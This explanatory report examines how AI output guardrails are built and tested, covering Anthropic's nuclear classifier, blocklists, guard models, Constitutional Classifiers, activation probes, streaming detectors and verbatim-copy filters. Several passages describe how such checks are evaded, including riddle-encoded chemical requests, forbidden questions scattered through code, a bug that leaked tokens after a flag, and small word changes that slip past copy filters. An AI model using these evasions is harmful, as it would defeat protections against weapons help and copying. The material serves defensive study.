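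They had been working together since April 2024, when the agency began to assess whether Claude could contribute to the spread of nuclear weapons. Its staff spent a year red-teaming Claude models in a secure environment. They then gave Anthropic a list of risk indicators, meant to separate worrying conversations about developing weapons from harmless ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. The agency prepared the list at a classification level that let it share the contents with Anthropic's team. Anthropic's policy and safeguards staff turned the list into a classifier, which the company announced in August 2025.

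An agency can describe what to look for without revealing it, as people often do. A soft-drink company could, without disclosing its secret recipe, ask a guardrail maker to flag every attempt to reconstruct it. The guardrail would flag right and wrong guesses alike because it couldn't tell them apart, which is good enough for spotting people who are after the recipe. This works less well if the policy is supposed to let wrong answers through, or if someone tries to work out the secret in a way the company couldn't mention without revealing part of it. An indicator that revealed part of a secret would have had to be left off the nuclear list.

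Anthropic and the agency tested the classifier on synthetic prompts, which are requests that no real user sent. The agency supplied examples, and Anthropic used them to generate hundreds more, some concerning and some benign. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk of nuclear weapons* puts the number at more than 300. Anthropic ran the prompts through the classifier and sent the results to the agency, which checked whether the scores matched the labels it expected. Anthropic then refined the classifier, and they repeated the cycle.

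The method let both sides inspect the same examples without breaking their own rules, but it also made the test easier than real use. Anthropic says the synthetic prompts were clear examples of harmful and benign exchanges, whereas a careful spy would disguise a harmful request. Repeating the cycle also inflated the results if Anthropic took its final figures from prompts it had already used to improve the classifier.

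### What the test figures imply

Anthropic reported that the classifier detected 94.8% of the harmful prompts and produced no false positives, and that 96.2% of all its labels were correct. The 5.2% of harmful prompts it missed are false negatives, which are easy to confuse with false positives. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* carries a correction because it first described the 5.2% as benign conversations labelled harmful.

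The three figures are enough to work out the mix of prompts, which Anthropic didn't state. Let h be the share of harmful ones. The classifier was right about 94.8% of these and about all of the others, so

0.948h + (1 − h) = 0.962, which gives h = 0.038 / 0.052 ≈ 0.73.

About 73% of the test prompts were therefore harmful, give or take two percentage points for rounding, whereas hardly any conversations in real traffic are. The headline accuracy of 96% depends on this mix. If 10 conversations in a million were concerning, a classifier that never flagged anything would be 99.999% accurate.

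The mix also means that the test contained few benign prompts. Taking 300 as the total, about 219 were harmful and 81 benign. As with a tester who never sees a forbidden answer, a clean result on so few leaves room for errors. When a test of n cases finds none, a good approximation for the highest error rate still compatible with it, at 95% confidence, is

3 / n = 3 / 81 ≈ 3.7%.

This is an upper limit, so the real rate could be far lower, but the test can't show that it is. The detection figure is also imprecise, since a sample of 219 harmful prompts leaves a range of roughly 91% to 97%.

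If 10 in a million conversations were concerning, the classifier would catch nine or ten of them. The number of false alarms would depend on which conversations the 3.7% limit applies to. The benign test prompts were about nuclear subjects, such as coursework or reactor design, and a conversation about a birthday cake is much less likely to set off the classifier. The table shows a crude calculation that applies 3.7% to every conversation, and another that assumes only 1,000 of the million involve nuclear subjects. Both the 1,000 and the base rate of 10 in a million are invented.

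| | 3.7% applied to all conversations | 3.7% applied only to nuclear ones |
|---|---|---|
| Concerning conversations flagged | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| Benign conversations that could set it off | 999,990 | 990 |
| False alarms | about 37,000 | about 37 |
| Flags that are correct | about 1 in 3,900 | about 1 in 5 |

A small team could easily review 47 flags, but 37,000 would overwhelm it. The benign prompts in the test therefore mattered at least as much as the harmful ones, yet they made up only about a quarter of the total. To show that the false positive rate on nuclear conversations was below 0.1%, Anthropic would have needed about 3,000 benign prompts with no false positives. Adding them would have been easy, because benign prompts about nuclear energy aren't secret and a model can write thousands in an hour.

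### What happened in real traffic

More synthetic prompts would not have solved everything, because the calculation assumes that the benign prompts resemble what benign users write. Anthropic ran the classifier on a percentage of Claude's traffic as a monitoring experiment and soon found that this assumption was wrong. Events in the Middle East had put nuclear weapons in the news, so people asked Claude about them, and the classifier flagged some of these conversations even though the users only wanted to follow the news.

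Nobody had been careless. The people who wrote the test prompts had pictured students, doctors and engineers, but after the policy was finished, a war changed what ordinary people wanted to know. A person who has just read about an attack on a nuclear site may well ask how long a country would need to build a bomb, which resembles a question that someone in a weapons programme might ask. The writers could not have learned from the agency's secrets or Claude's training data which questions people would be asking that month.

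Anthropic caught these mistakes with what it calls hierarchical summarisation, a later step that reviews several flagged conversations together. With that context, the step correctly identified the exchanges as harmless discussion of current events. This was possible because the classifier was only monitoring traffic. A guardrail that has to block an answer before the user reads it can't wait for a batch of similar conversations, so the same classifier would do more damage if it were used to block answers. Anthropic didn't say how many false alarms there were or what share of all flags they made up. Those two numbers would be more useful than the result on the synthetic prompts.

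The company did report that the classifier flagged deliberately concerning prompts that some of its own red-teamers sent Claude during routine tests. The testers didn't know the classifier was running, so they hadn't written their prompts with it in mind, which makes this better evidence than the synthetic test in one respect. But unlike these testers, a real offender would try not to seem concerning.

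Anthropic also said it would share the approach with the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body for companies that build the most advanced models, and a spokesperson told FedScoop that other companies could easily implement it. Sharing it would spread the agency's knowledge to developers who have no nuclear experts, along with any gap in the list of indicators. Someone who found a question the list missed could then try it on every model that relied on the list.

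### Khlaaf's objection

Heidy Khlaaf, who has a background in nuclear safety, thinks the exercise proves very little. She is the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry. According to the institute's summary of her view, Anthropic's promise is both a magic trick and security theatre. She argues that a language model is only as good as its training data, so if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets, the classifier has nothing to protect.

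Khlaaf made the point more exactly in *Anthropic Has a Plan to Keep Its AI From Building a Nuclear Weapon* (Gault, 2025). She said that if the agency probed a model with no sensitive nuclear material in its training data, the results don't show that the probing was thorough, because they may only reflect the model's lack of knowledge. In her view, a list of indicators based on such results and on common nuclear knowledge would be quite inadequate. It would also fall far short of what nuclear experts mean by safeguards, which are the inspections and accounting that verify that nobody has diverted nuclear material to weapons. Khlaaf knows that field well, and criticised the use of generative AI in nuclear licensing in *Fission for Algorithms* (Guerra and Khlaaf, 2025).

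Anthropic replied to Gault that much of its safety work is building systems early to identify and reduce future risks, and that the classifier is an example. It said that working with the agency lets it assess the risks properly and create safeguards against misuse.

Khlaaf and Anthropic are partly addressing different questions. Khlaaf asks whether the tests showed that the list was complete, and Anthropic answers that a safeguard is worth having before the danger arrives. Both could be right, since adding a safeguard early can be sensible even though the absence of harm so far doesn't show that it works.

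The claim that the classifier has nothing to protect is the weaker half of her case. A model may not need secret information to produce something that a government would want to keep secret. Princeton CITP's *AI "Born Secret"?* describes how John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate, designed a nuclear weapon on paper in 1976 using only public information. The US government classified his work and made it illegal to distribute. If a student could do that, a model trained on much of the public web might get some of the way, and current models are far better at physics than those of 2025. The classifier also assesses what the user is trying to do, and the company would want to know about someone who asks for help with a bomb even if the model knows too little to give a useful answer.

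Having a design is also far from having a weapon. The industry's own assessment, the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* (2026), holds that physical barriers and mature security arrangements substantially reduce the risk that AI adds to nuclear materials and facilities, and that biology and cybersecurity lack this protection. This gives Khlaaf some support, since it suggests that a conversation classifier is a minor part of what stops people from building bombs. The Forum still recommends assessing the risks in advance.

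Her point about the probing is much stronger, and it doesn't depend on how dangerous Claude is. A chemist who tests tap water for lead first tries her kit on a sample that contains lead, because a kit that never reacts would give the same result as clean water. The agency's red-teamers had no comparable sample unless the model they were probing knew something dangerous. Anthropic's best answer would be that the indicators came mainly from what the agency's experts already knew about weapons, and only a little from Claude's answers. In its announcement, Anthropic describes the list as "informed by" the red-teaming but doesn't specify how much came from each source.

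### What would settle it

The most direct evidence would be the results of the agency's year of tests. If Claude, with its safeguards off, gave answers that the experts considered dangerous, then it contained information that needed guarding and the tests found it. If it gave none, Khlaaf's doubt remains, and the agency would need an equivalent of the chemist's sample. It could train a model on restricted material inside a government facility and try the same prompts on it. A less alarming option would be to hide harmless invented facts in a model, as Greenblatt and colleagues hid abilities behind a password, and see whether the red-teamers' methods can extract them. That would test the methods, though not the nuclear content of the prompts.

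Neither experiment would show whether the list is complete enough. To test that, experts with clearance who did not help write it could list the routes to a weapon themselves, including the secret parts, and count how many the indicators cover. They could publish the percentage without revealing the routes. They could also write new prompts, disguised as a real offender would disguise them, and report how many the classifier caught. A result of 60% would confirm Khlaaf's complaint that the list is insufficient, while a result near 100% would greatly weaken it, wherever the list came from.

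Little of this is likely to become public. The Frontier Model Forum's *AI-Nuclear Workstream* releases material only after experts have reviewed it, on the grounds that publications about AI and nuclear threats could themselves be hazardous. The reason is fair, but outsiders have to trust the parties who built the classifier. Newer models haven't come with more public evidence either. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 lists evaluations for chemical and biological weapons and for hacking, but none for nuclear weapons. It describes the training data in the same general terms as before, so nobody can use it to check whether the data included anything sensitive.

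The arrangement also depends on the agency's continued help. In early 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop working with Anthropic's technology, after the company refused to drop its limits on fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* (Salem, 2026) reported that March that, according to an NNSA spokesperson, the Energy Department was reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic and its uses of the company's technology. Anthropic could keep running the classifier without the agency, but it would have no authorised way to learn when an indicator was outdated or a new one was needed.

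## Building the detector

A policy has no effect until a detector applies it to the model's answers. Every detector, from a word list to a combination of classifiers, needs somebody to supply something in advance, such as exact names, definitions, labelled examples or access to the model.

### Lists of words and names

In late November 2024, users discovered that ChatGPT could not write the name "David Mayer". According to a report in the AI Incident Database, the chatbot stopped partway through its answer, deleted the text it had already shown and displayed an error message. Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024) listed five more names with the same effect: Brian Hood, Jonathan Turley, Jonathan Zittrain, David Faber and Guido Scorza. The names worked normally in OpenAI's API, which suggests that the cause was a filter in the ChatGPT product rather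 than the model's training.

Brian Hood's name was probably the first that the filter blocked. ChatGPT had claimed that Hood, an Australian mayor, had been found guilty in a bribery case. His lawyers said he had alerted the authorities to the bribes, Fortune (2023) reported. Hood threatened to sue, and Ars Technica suspects that OpenAI introduced the filter in response. ChatGPT had also accused Turley, a law professor, of sexual harassment, citing a Washington Post article that never existed. Because searching the training data could not have turned up that article, OpenAI could learn about such inventions only by testing the model or from complaints.

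A blocklist needs the exact words in advance. It takes almost no compute and behaves predictably, but it ignores what the answer says about the person. A teacher with a pupil called David Mayer couldn't get help sorting a class list, while a false claim about "the mayor who was jailed over the banknote bribes" would pass because it doesn't include a name. OpenAI later said that one of its tools had flagged Mayer's name by mistake, and removed the block.

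A list also gives outsiders a way to interrupt the chatbot. Riley Goodside, a prompt engineer, wrote Mayer's name faintly on a picture of an equation, and ChatGPT stopped when it processed the picture. Ars Technica pointed out that website owners could keep ChatGPT from handling a page by adding one of the listed names to it.

Lists work best for words that have no innocent use in a product, such as a bank's code name for an unannounced merger. For phone numbers and similar details, a designer can describe the type instead of listing every example. *OneShield* (DeLuca, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of IBM detectors. The one for personal information finds suspicious pieces of text, labels each as one of 13 types and uses the surrounding words to judge how sensitive it is. OneShield runs its detectors in parallel, so the user waits only as long as the slowest one takes.

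### Guard models

A guard model is a language model trained to judge text, so it can recognise investment advice. Such advice can be phrased in too many ways for a list or a pattern to cover.

Llama Guard 4 has 12 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) and runs on a single graphics processor. According to Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats*, deployers prompt it to assess only the last message of a conversation. If that message is an answer, the prompt must also include the user's request. Meta optimised the model for English and leaves deployers to test it in other languages.

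Although a guard model replies in words, software can turn the reply into a score. Wang and Li (2025), in *OpenGuardrails*, do this with the first token of the reply, which is either "safe" or "unsafe". Before choosing it, the guard model computes a number for each option, z(safe) and z(unsafe). The probability of "unsafe" is then

p = e^z(unsafe) / (e^z(safe) + e^z(unsafe)).

If z(safe) is larger by 1, p is about 0.27. The guard model would most likely write "safe", but a deployer with a threshold of 0.25 would block the answer.

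A guard model's rules come mostly from its training examples. Alibaba's Qwen team trained its guard model on 1.19 million examples, according to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025). Some came in pairs, such as "How to make a bomb" and "How to make a cake", so that the model would not learn to treat the word "make" as dangerous. Models with refusal training seldom write harmful answers, so the team used models without it to generate them. Several Qwen models then voted on the labels, which largely agreed with a small set of human labels.

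The Qwen3Guard team wanted a label for cases on which reasonable policies differ. It split the examples into two halves and trained a strict model and a lenient model on each half by changing the proportion of safe to unsafe examples. Each pair then judged the half it had not trained on, and the team labelled an example "controversial" if the two models disagreed. A deployer can run Qwen3Guard in strict mode, which treats controversial text as unsafe, or in loose mode, which treats it as safe.

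To compare guard models, the team used F1, a measure that combines precision (the share of flagged texts that really are forbidden) with recall (the share of forbidden texts that the detector flags):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

The table shows average scores for judging answers in English. A perfect detector scores 100. Google built ShieldGemma, its guard model, on its Gemma 2 model and trained it with the help of synthetic data.

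| Guard model | Parameters | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 8 billion | 70.7 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 12 billion | 67.5 |
| ShieldGemma | 9 billion | 62.2 |
| ShieldGemma | 27 billion | 65.9 |
| Qwen3Guard | 0.6 billion | 82.0 |
| Qwen3Guard | 8 billion | 83.9 |

Model size explains little of this. The smallest Qwen3Guard beat a ShieldGemma 45 times as large, and Llama Guard got slightly worse from one version to the next. The Qwen team ran the comparison and counted the better of Qwen3Guard's two modes on each benchmark. That made little difference here, since the 8-billion-parameter version would still have averaged 83.6 with strict mode on every benchmark.

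The choice of mode made more difference for requests. On Aegis, a benchmark with strict rules, the same version scored 91.4 in strict mode and 76.0 in loose mode. On a more permissive benchmark from OpenAI, it scored 68.8 in strict mode and 81.3 in loose mode. The gaps came entirely from whose rules each benchmark followed. The bank's compliance officer and head of customer service would likewise score the same detector differently. A deployer that chooses a guard model by its average score may therefore get one that enforces somebody else's policy.

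Guard models can also check for problems other than harm. IBM Research's *Granite Guardian 4.1 8B* (2026) describes an 8-billion-parameter model, released in April 2026, that can check whether an answer agrees with a document. In an IBM example using an earlier version, a chatbot says that an Andy Warhol film was first shown in December 1922. The document it was given says July 1964, and 1922 is the birth year of the man who showed the film. The guard model flags the error. The bank could use this check to catch a chatbot that misquotes the fees in a fund's brochure, and it would need only the brochure.

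Granite Guardian returns either a quick yes-or-no answer or a full written explanation. Deployers can write their own criteria, but IBM says these require testing. IBM also says it trained and tested the model only on English. It recommends its main guard models for monitoring and spot checks, and offers a much smaller model, with 38 million parameters, for detecting hate, abuse and profanity when speed matters more.

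### Constitutional Classifiers

The bank's customers mostly ask plain questions, but somebody who wants help with a chemical weapon will disguise the request. A classifier for dangerous subjects therefore has to learn from disguised examples too. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, published in January 2025, Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic described how they produced them:

1. They wrote a constitution. Its forbidden classes included purifying restricted chemicals, and its allowed classes included explaining high-school chemistry.
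2. They had a model without refusal training write requests for all the classes, then harmful and harmless answers to each request. Another model removed any refusals that had slipped in.
3. They multiplied the examples by translating them, rewording them and wrapping them in known jailbreaks, often several at once. A model also wrote new attacks from descriptions of old ones.
4. They added a large pool of ordinary harmless text, collected from contractors and not from Claude's users, so that the classifiers would learn to leave it alone.
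5. They trained one classifier to judge requests and another to judge answers.

The answer classifier computes a new score after every token, and the system stops the answer as soon as a score passes the threshold. To reflect this in training, the researchers first used the classifier's score at each token separately, then gradually replaced it with the highest score so far.

This method requires a description of the forbidden subject and some idea of how people might disguise it, but not the training data of the model that the classifiers guard.

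The first version was far too strict and refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. The researchers then expanded the allowed classes, adjusted the thresholds and built the classifiers from a smaller model. The new version raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000. It also increased the computing needed to run the model by 23.7%.

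The 0.38% figure is for classifiers that cover only chemical weapons, whereas the version that refused 44% also covered biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. When the researchers applied the improved method to the broader constitution, the false positive rate was about 1.74%, which is far below 44% but more than four times 0.38%.

### Judging the answer together with the request

Separate classifiers for requests and answers can miss harmful exchanges whose meaning is clear only when the two are read together. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a user who asks how to capture "winter's breath" from "sun's fire" and "sea's gift", with clues that let the model infer that these mean hydrochloric acid, hydrogen and salt. The model replies in the same language, so a classifier that receives only the reply gets what looks like poetry. In another attack, the user scatters the words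 of a forbidden question through computer code and has the model put them together.

An exchange classifier makes both tricks harder because it scores the reply alongside the clues or the code. Anthropic didn't need to train one specially because its existing request classifier worked well on whole exchanges. In red-teaming, the exchange classifier had about half as many serious failures per attempt as the separate classifiers.

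The new detector also cost about 50% more, because Anthropic replaced the small model that checked answers with a larger one that checked the whole exchange. Most of the money went on checking ordinary conversations, such as those about recipes or homework.

### A cheap check before an expensive one

A cascade avoids much of this waste. A classifier that uses little compute checks every exchange and passes the suspicious ones to a second classifier that uses more, which decides whether to block. The first classifier can be oversensitive, because its false alarms only trigger a second check and don't affect the user. But it must miss very little, because the second classifier checks only what the first one flags. Cunningham and colleagues set the first classifier's threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of their red-teaming examples.

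The saving is easy to calculate. Let the cost of running the expensive classifier on all traffic be 1. If the cheap one costs c on the same traffic and passes on a share s, the cascade costs

c + s.

In Anthropic's first cascade, the first-stage classifier used about a third as much compute as the second-stage classifier and passed on about 10% of traffic. The cascade therefore used 0.333 + 0.10 ≈ 0.43 times the compute needed to run the second-stage classifier on all traffic. The first stage accounted for 0.333 / 0.433 ≈ 77% of the cascade's compute. Even if it had passed on nothing, the cascade would still have used a third as much compute as the second-stage classifier alone, so the best way to save more was to find a first check that used less.

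The cascade cut compute by a factor of 5.4 compared with the single exchange classifier. The arithmetic above explains only part of that reduction. Anthropic had also rebuilt the more compute-intensive classifier from a newer model and made its software more efficient, and these changes alone reduced compute threefold.

The first check can look for a subject rather than for harm. OpenAI has used a fast classifier that only determines whether a conversation is about biology, and conversations that are go to a slower classifier. The designers of the fast classifier had to specify the subject in advance, but not how an attacker might approach it.

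Another option is to escalate the cases where the first classifier is least confident. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) tested this with ResponseGuard, a guard model for text and images. When the least confident half of cases was escalated, the model's error rate on the rest fell from 17.2% to 5.5%. Escalating half of all traffic would be expensive for a large chatbot, but a deployer with few users might accept the cost.

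### Probes

The cheapest first check reuses the activations that the guarded model has already computed, which contain information about what it is writing. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results:

z(t) = W · ψ(t) + b

p(t) = σ(z(t)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z(t))).

Here t is the token's position and ψ(t) is the list of activations at that position from every layer of the model. W is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a constant. Training sets W and b. The · means multiplying the two lists item by item and adding up the results. The function σ turns the raw score z(t) into p(t), the estimated probability that the exchange is harmful.

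For a model with 46 layers and 4,096 activations in each, the probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, or roughly 21,000 times as many.

A single token can produce a high score by accident, so Cunningham and colleagues average the last M scores:

z̄(t) = [z(t) + z(t−1) + … + z(t−M+1)] / M.

The average covers M = 16 tokens. If 15 tokens score −2 and one scores 8, the average is −1.375, which gives a probability of 20%, while the highest score alone would give 99.97%. In actual use, a running average that gives recent tokens more weight replaces this one, because the software then has to store only one number.

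Training the probe is harder than running it, because each training example has one label for the whole exchange, while the probe has to give a score at every token. Many harmful answers begin harmlessly. "Mix the two powders in a dry bowl" could begin a cake recipe or instructions for making a bomb. If half the training answers with this opening are harmful, ordinary training pushes the probe towards a 50% probability of harm at this sentence, when it should wait for more text.

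The researchers solved this by giving more weight to the tokens with the highest scores. For an exchange of T tokens, the quantity that training tries to minimise, called the loss, is

L = Σ w(t) × BCE(y, σ(z̄(t)))

w(t) = e^(z̄(t)/κ) / Σ e^(z̄(s)/κ).

Both sums run over the positions from M to T, with s standing for each position in turn. The label y is 1 for a harmful exchange and 0 for a harmless one. BCE, short for binary cross-entropy, is a standard penalty for a wrong probability p:

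BCE(y, p) = −y ln p − (1 − y) ln(1 − p).

The weights w(t) add up to 1. The constant κ controls how strongly they favour high scores. A very large κ would weight all positions equally. The researchers set κ to 1.

Suppose an exchange has only two positions, and the averaged score is −3 at the first and 3 at the second. The table compares the loss under equal weights with the loss under the researchers' weights.

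| | Equal weights | Researchers' weights |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange is harmful | 1.55 | 0.06 |
| Exchange is harmless | 1.55 | 3.04 |

If the exchange is harmful, the probe was right to give a low score at the opening and a high one later, and the new loss hardly penalises the low score. If the exchange is harmless, the high score is a false alarm that would have cut off a good answer, and the penalty roughly doubles.

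On a fixed set of about 7,000 attempted jailbreaks, the probe did almost as well as the expensive classifier. It flagged more harmless scientific requests, however. The two also tended to make different mistakes, so combining them worked better than either alone. In the final system, the probe monitors everything and passes on about 5.5% of traffic. For those exchanges, the final score is

0.55 × (the probe's score) + 0.45 × (the classifier's score).

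Because the probe uses almost no compute, c + s is now about 0.055, an eighth of the first cascade's 0.43. This matches the eightfold saving that Cunningham and colleagues report. The next table gives the results for all four systems, with compute shown relative to the separate classifiers.

| System | Relative cost | Real traffic flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for requests and answers | 100 | 0.073% |
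| Single exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two classifiers | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The last system uses about one-fortieth of the compute that the single exchange classifier uses. If the separate classifiers added about 24% to the compute needed to run the model, as in 2025, the last system would add less than 1%.

The flag rate improved much less, falling from 0.073% to 0.050% in the table, and two of the systems that used more compute flagged less than the final one. Anthropic also compares its 0.05%, measured on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025, with 0.38% from the year before, but this comparison is less fair because the earlier figure came from different classifiers with a different constitution. The main achievement was therefore to make the safeguard run on little compute while keeping false alarms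 rare.

A deployer can't copy this system unless it has access to the model's activations. The bank doesn't, because it rents its model from another company. With published weights, a deployer could build a probe without the model's training data. But a probe works only with the model whose activations it was trained on, so a deployer that changes models needs a new probe. *Kelp* (2025) describes a somewhat larger attachment of this type, with 20 million parameters, that also tracks how the risk develops during an answer. In its makers' tests, it beat the streaming version of Qwen3Guard on most datasets.

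### Scoring half an answer

Deployers without access to activations need a separate guard model that can judge unfinished text. The Qwen team built a streaming version of Qwen3Guard for this, and had to find the token at which each harmful training answer became harmful. They cut each answer off at every possible point and had several models continue it. If at least 85% of the continuations were harmful or controversial, another model judged whether the text before the cut was unsafe on its own. The team took the first token that met both conditions as the point where the answer became harmful.

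This version scored only about two points lower than the one that judges finished answers. But it is designed to flag text only once the text is already harmful. *Predict, Don't React* (Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "To build a bomb, first you must". Those words don't help anyone build a bomb, so a detector that looks for the boundary may let them pass, even though almost anything that follows will be forbidden.

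The guard model StreamGuard predicts how harmful the rest of an answer is likely to be. For each training target, four models wrote four continuations each, and another guard model scored all 16. The target was the average score. If 12 continuations scored 1 and four scored 0, the target would be 0.75.

In a test on 813 harmful answers in which people had marked the first harmful sentence, StreamGuard flagged 92.6% by the end of that sentence and missed 4.9% entirely. The streaming version of Qwen3Guard flagged 89.9% by that point and missed 7.9%. On harmless answers that resemble harmful ones, both had false positive rates of about 4.5%.

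In 91% of the test answers, however, the first harmful sentence was also the first sentence of the answer. The test therefore provides little evidence about answers that start harmlessly and turn harmful later, which are the hardest to judge early. StreamGuard's forecasts also depend on the models that wrote the continuations, which were ordinary Llama and Qwen models. A model with unusual training might continue the same sentence differently. A deployer could reduce this risk by generating continuations with its own model, which requires only the ability to run it.

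### Stopping the answer or holding it back

A deployer must also decide how much text the user can read before the detector has checked it. If a model writes 50 tokens a second, a 400-token answer takes eight seconds. Holding the answer back until the detector has judged all of it makes the user wait those eight seconds plus the time for the check. Showing each token immediately removes the wait. Forbidden text can be deleted afterwards, as ChatGPT did with David Mayer's name, but the user may already have read it.

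A compromise is to hold back one sentence at a time. *SentGuard* (2026) describes a guard model that checks each sentence while the main model writes the next, so the check adds little delay. With 25-token sentences at the same speed, the user would wait about half a second for the first sentence. Stopping early also saves computation. On five benchmarks, SentGuard cut harmful answers short by an average of 64 to 451 tokens.

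ResponseGuard, the guard model for text and images, can also check an answer sentence by sentence. In its makers' test it interrupted 95% of harmful answers, and half of those stops came within the first 7% of the text. As *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* explains, the content of a harmful answer is usually settled within a sentence or two. But the researchers chose a sensitive threshold for this test, and a deployer that wanted few false positives would catch fewer harmful answers. Detectors that write out their reasoning first are too slow to check every sentence, so a bank that used gpt-oss-safeguard to apply a detailed policy would have to hold back the whole answer until the check finished.

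The choice depends on how much of a forbidden answer is enough to cause harm. Instructions for a weapon have many steps, so stopping after the first few still prevents most of the damage. A phone number or a recommendation to buy the Hartwell fund causes harm in a single sentence, so the detector has to check that sentence before the user receives it. The bank's answers are short, so it can hold back each one until the detector has checked all of it.

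Whichever method a deployer chooses, the software around the detector has to implement it correctly. In a red-teaming programme to which Anthropic invited 405 people, one participant appeared to have beaten the classifiers. Sharma and colleagues traced the result to a programming error. The classifier had flagged the answer, but the system sent up to 128 more tokens afterwards.

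## Blocking text copied from the training data

A guardrail that blocks copied text, such as a page of a novel or the lyrics of a song, has to compare the answer with the original, because classifiers that judge meaning can't recognise a copy. Undisclosed training data is the most serious obstacle to this comparison.

Models memorise only part of their training data. They are most likely to memorise text that appears many times, and larger models memorise more. *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) reports that a version of GPT-3 could continue the text almost word for word for 30 of 42 open-source licences, which programmers paste into many projects, but for only 7 of 77 openings of famous novels.

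### How a matching filter works

A matching filter compares the answer with the training text while the model is writing. Searching trillions of words at every step would be too slow, so Ippolito and colleagues used a Bloom filter, a compact record of which items are on a list. With ten-word sequences, it works like this:

1. The developer cuts the training text into all its sequences of ten consecutive words: words 1 to 10, words 2 to 11, and so on.
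2. It sets up a long row of bits, all of them 0. Seven hash functions, which are formulas that turn any text into a random-looking but repeatable number, give each sequence seven positions in the row. The developer changes the bits at those positions to 1.
3. When the model proposes its next word, the software joins it to the previous nine and calculates the seven positions. If any of those bits is 0, the training text doesn't contain the sequence. If all seven are 1, the filter reports a match.
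4. After a match, the software blocks the answer or makes the model pick another word.

The researchers' own version used tokens instead of whole words and made the model pick another token. Running 10,000 checks took only about 50 milliseconds on one processor core.

A Bloom filter never misses an exact copy of a stored sequence, because all seven of its bits are 1. But it sometimes reports a match for a new sequence, when other sequences happen to have set the same bits. Let m be the number of bits, N the number of entries and k the number of hash functions. Once all the entries are in, the chance that a particular bit is still 0 is about e^(−kN/m). A false match needs k bits that are all 1, so its probability is

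p = (1 − e^(−kN/m))^k.

With ten bits per entry and seven hash functions, this gives

p = (1 − e^(−0.7))^7 ≈ 0.008, or 0.8%.

A training text of 15 trillion words contains nearly 15 trillion ten-word sequences. The filter uses ten bits per sequence, so it needs 150 trillion bits, or about 19 terabytes. A company that can train a model on that much text can afford the storage.

An error rate of 0.8% is less impressive than it sounds, because the filter runs a check at almost every word. A 400-word answer contains 391 ten-word sequences, so even a completely original one would produce about three false matches. That does little harm if the model only has to pick another word three times. If a single match blocks the whole answer, the filter becomes useless unless it has more memory:

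| Bits per entry | Hash functions | False matches per check | Size for 15 trillion entries | Original 400-word answers blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7 | 0.8% | 19 terabytes | 96% |
| 20 | 14 | 0.007% | 38 terabytes | 2.6% |
| 30 | 21 | 0.00005% | 56 terabytes | 0.02% |

A solution that needs less memory is to keep the smallest filter and block only after three matches in a row. Three consecutive false matches are about as rare as a single false match with the filter in the last row of the table, and any copied passage of 12 words produces three real matches. The filter would then miss copies of 10 or 11 words, which hardly matters for a novel.

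Some real matches are also harmless. When Ippolito and colleagues checked a collection of summaries of US bills, 89% of the correct summaries contained at least one match. Some of these were false matches, but others came from names that a summary can't avoid, such as "Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974". In a set of Russian texts, 43% of all ten-token sequences matched, because the model's tokens suited English and ten of them covered only a few Russian words. A developer can reduce these errors by matching longer sequences, or by not checking against documents that it is willing to let the model copy.

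The method worked very well against exact copies. Without the filter, the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-Neo reproduced more than 12,000 test passages from its training data word for word. With the filter, it reproduced four, all of which appeared too rarely in the data for the researchers to have stored them.

### How small changes defeat it

Suppose a model writes: "It is a truth universally acknowledged, that a single gentleman in possession of a good fortune, must be in need of a wife." Jane Austen wrote "man" instead of "gentleman" and "want" instead of "need", but the other 21 words are hers. The changed words are the tenth and twentieth, so no exact copy is longer than nine words, and a filter that looks for ten-word matches doesn't block the sentence. If every tenth word of a text is changed, every ten-word sequence contains a change, however long the text is, so 90% of a novel can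 pass.

A filter for five-word sequences from the training data would catch this sentence, which still contains ten of them. It would also match many ordinary phrases, so the developer would have to choose between missing altered copies and blocking original text.

A filter that blocks verbatim copying can cause the model to make small changes to the text it copies. When the filter rejects a word, the model picks the next most probable one, which may be a synonym or "&" instead of "and", and then often continues with the original text. Ippolito and colleagues found that GPT-Neo sometimes did this under their filter, producing text that a reader would consider a copy.

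The researchers found the same weakness in a commercial product, GitHub's coding assistant Copilot. In 2022 Copilot had an optional filter that suppressed suggestions matching about 150 characters of public code. The filter blocked a well-known function from the video game Quake. But when the user's existing code had French variable names, Copilot produced the same function with French names, and the filter let it through. Even without such prompting, some copies passed the filter because they contained small errors or different capitalization. Before publishing, the researchers told GitHub and OpenAI, which had built the underlying model. GitHub planned to keep developing the filter, so these results describe Copilot as it was then.

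### Who can build one

Only someone with the training data can build a filter that covers all of it. Ippolito and colleagues didn't have GPT-3's training data, so they tested their filter on GPT-Neo, whose training data is public. Most deployers don't have their model's training data either.

A deployer can still build a filter from texts it wants to protect. A software company could use public code, as GitHub did. A bank could use its unpublished internal reports to stop its chatbot from quoting one that someone had pasted into a conversation.

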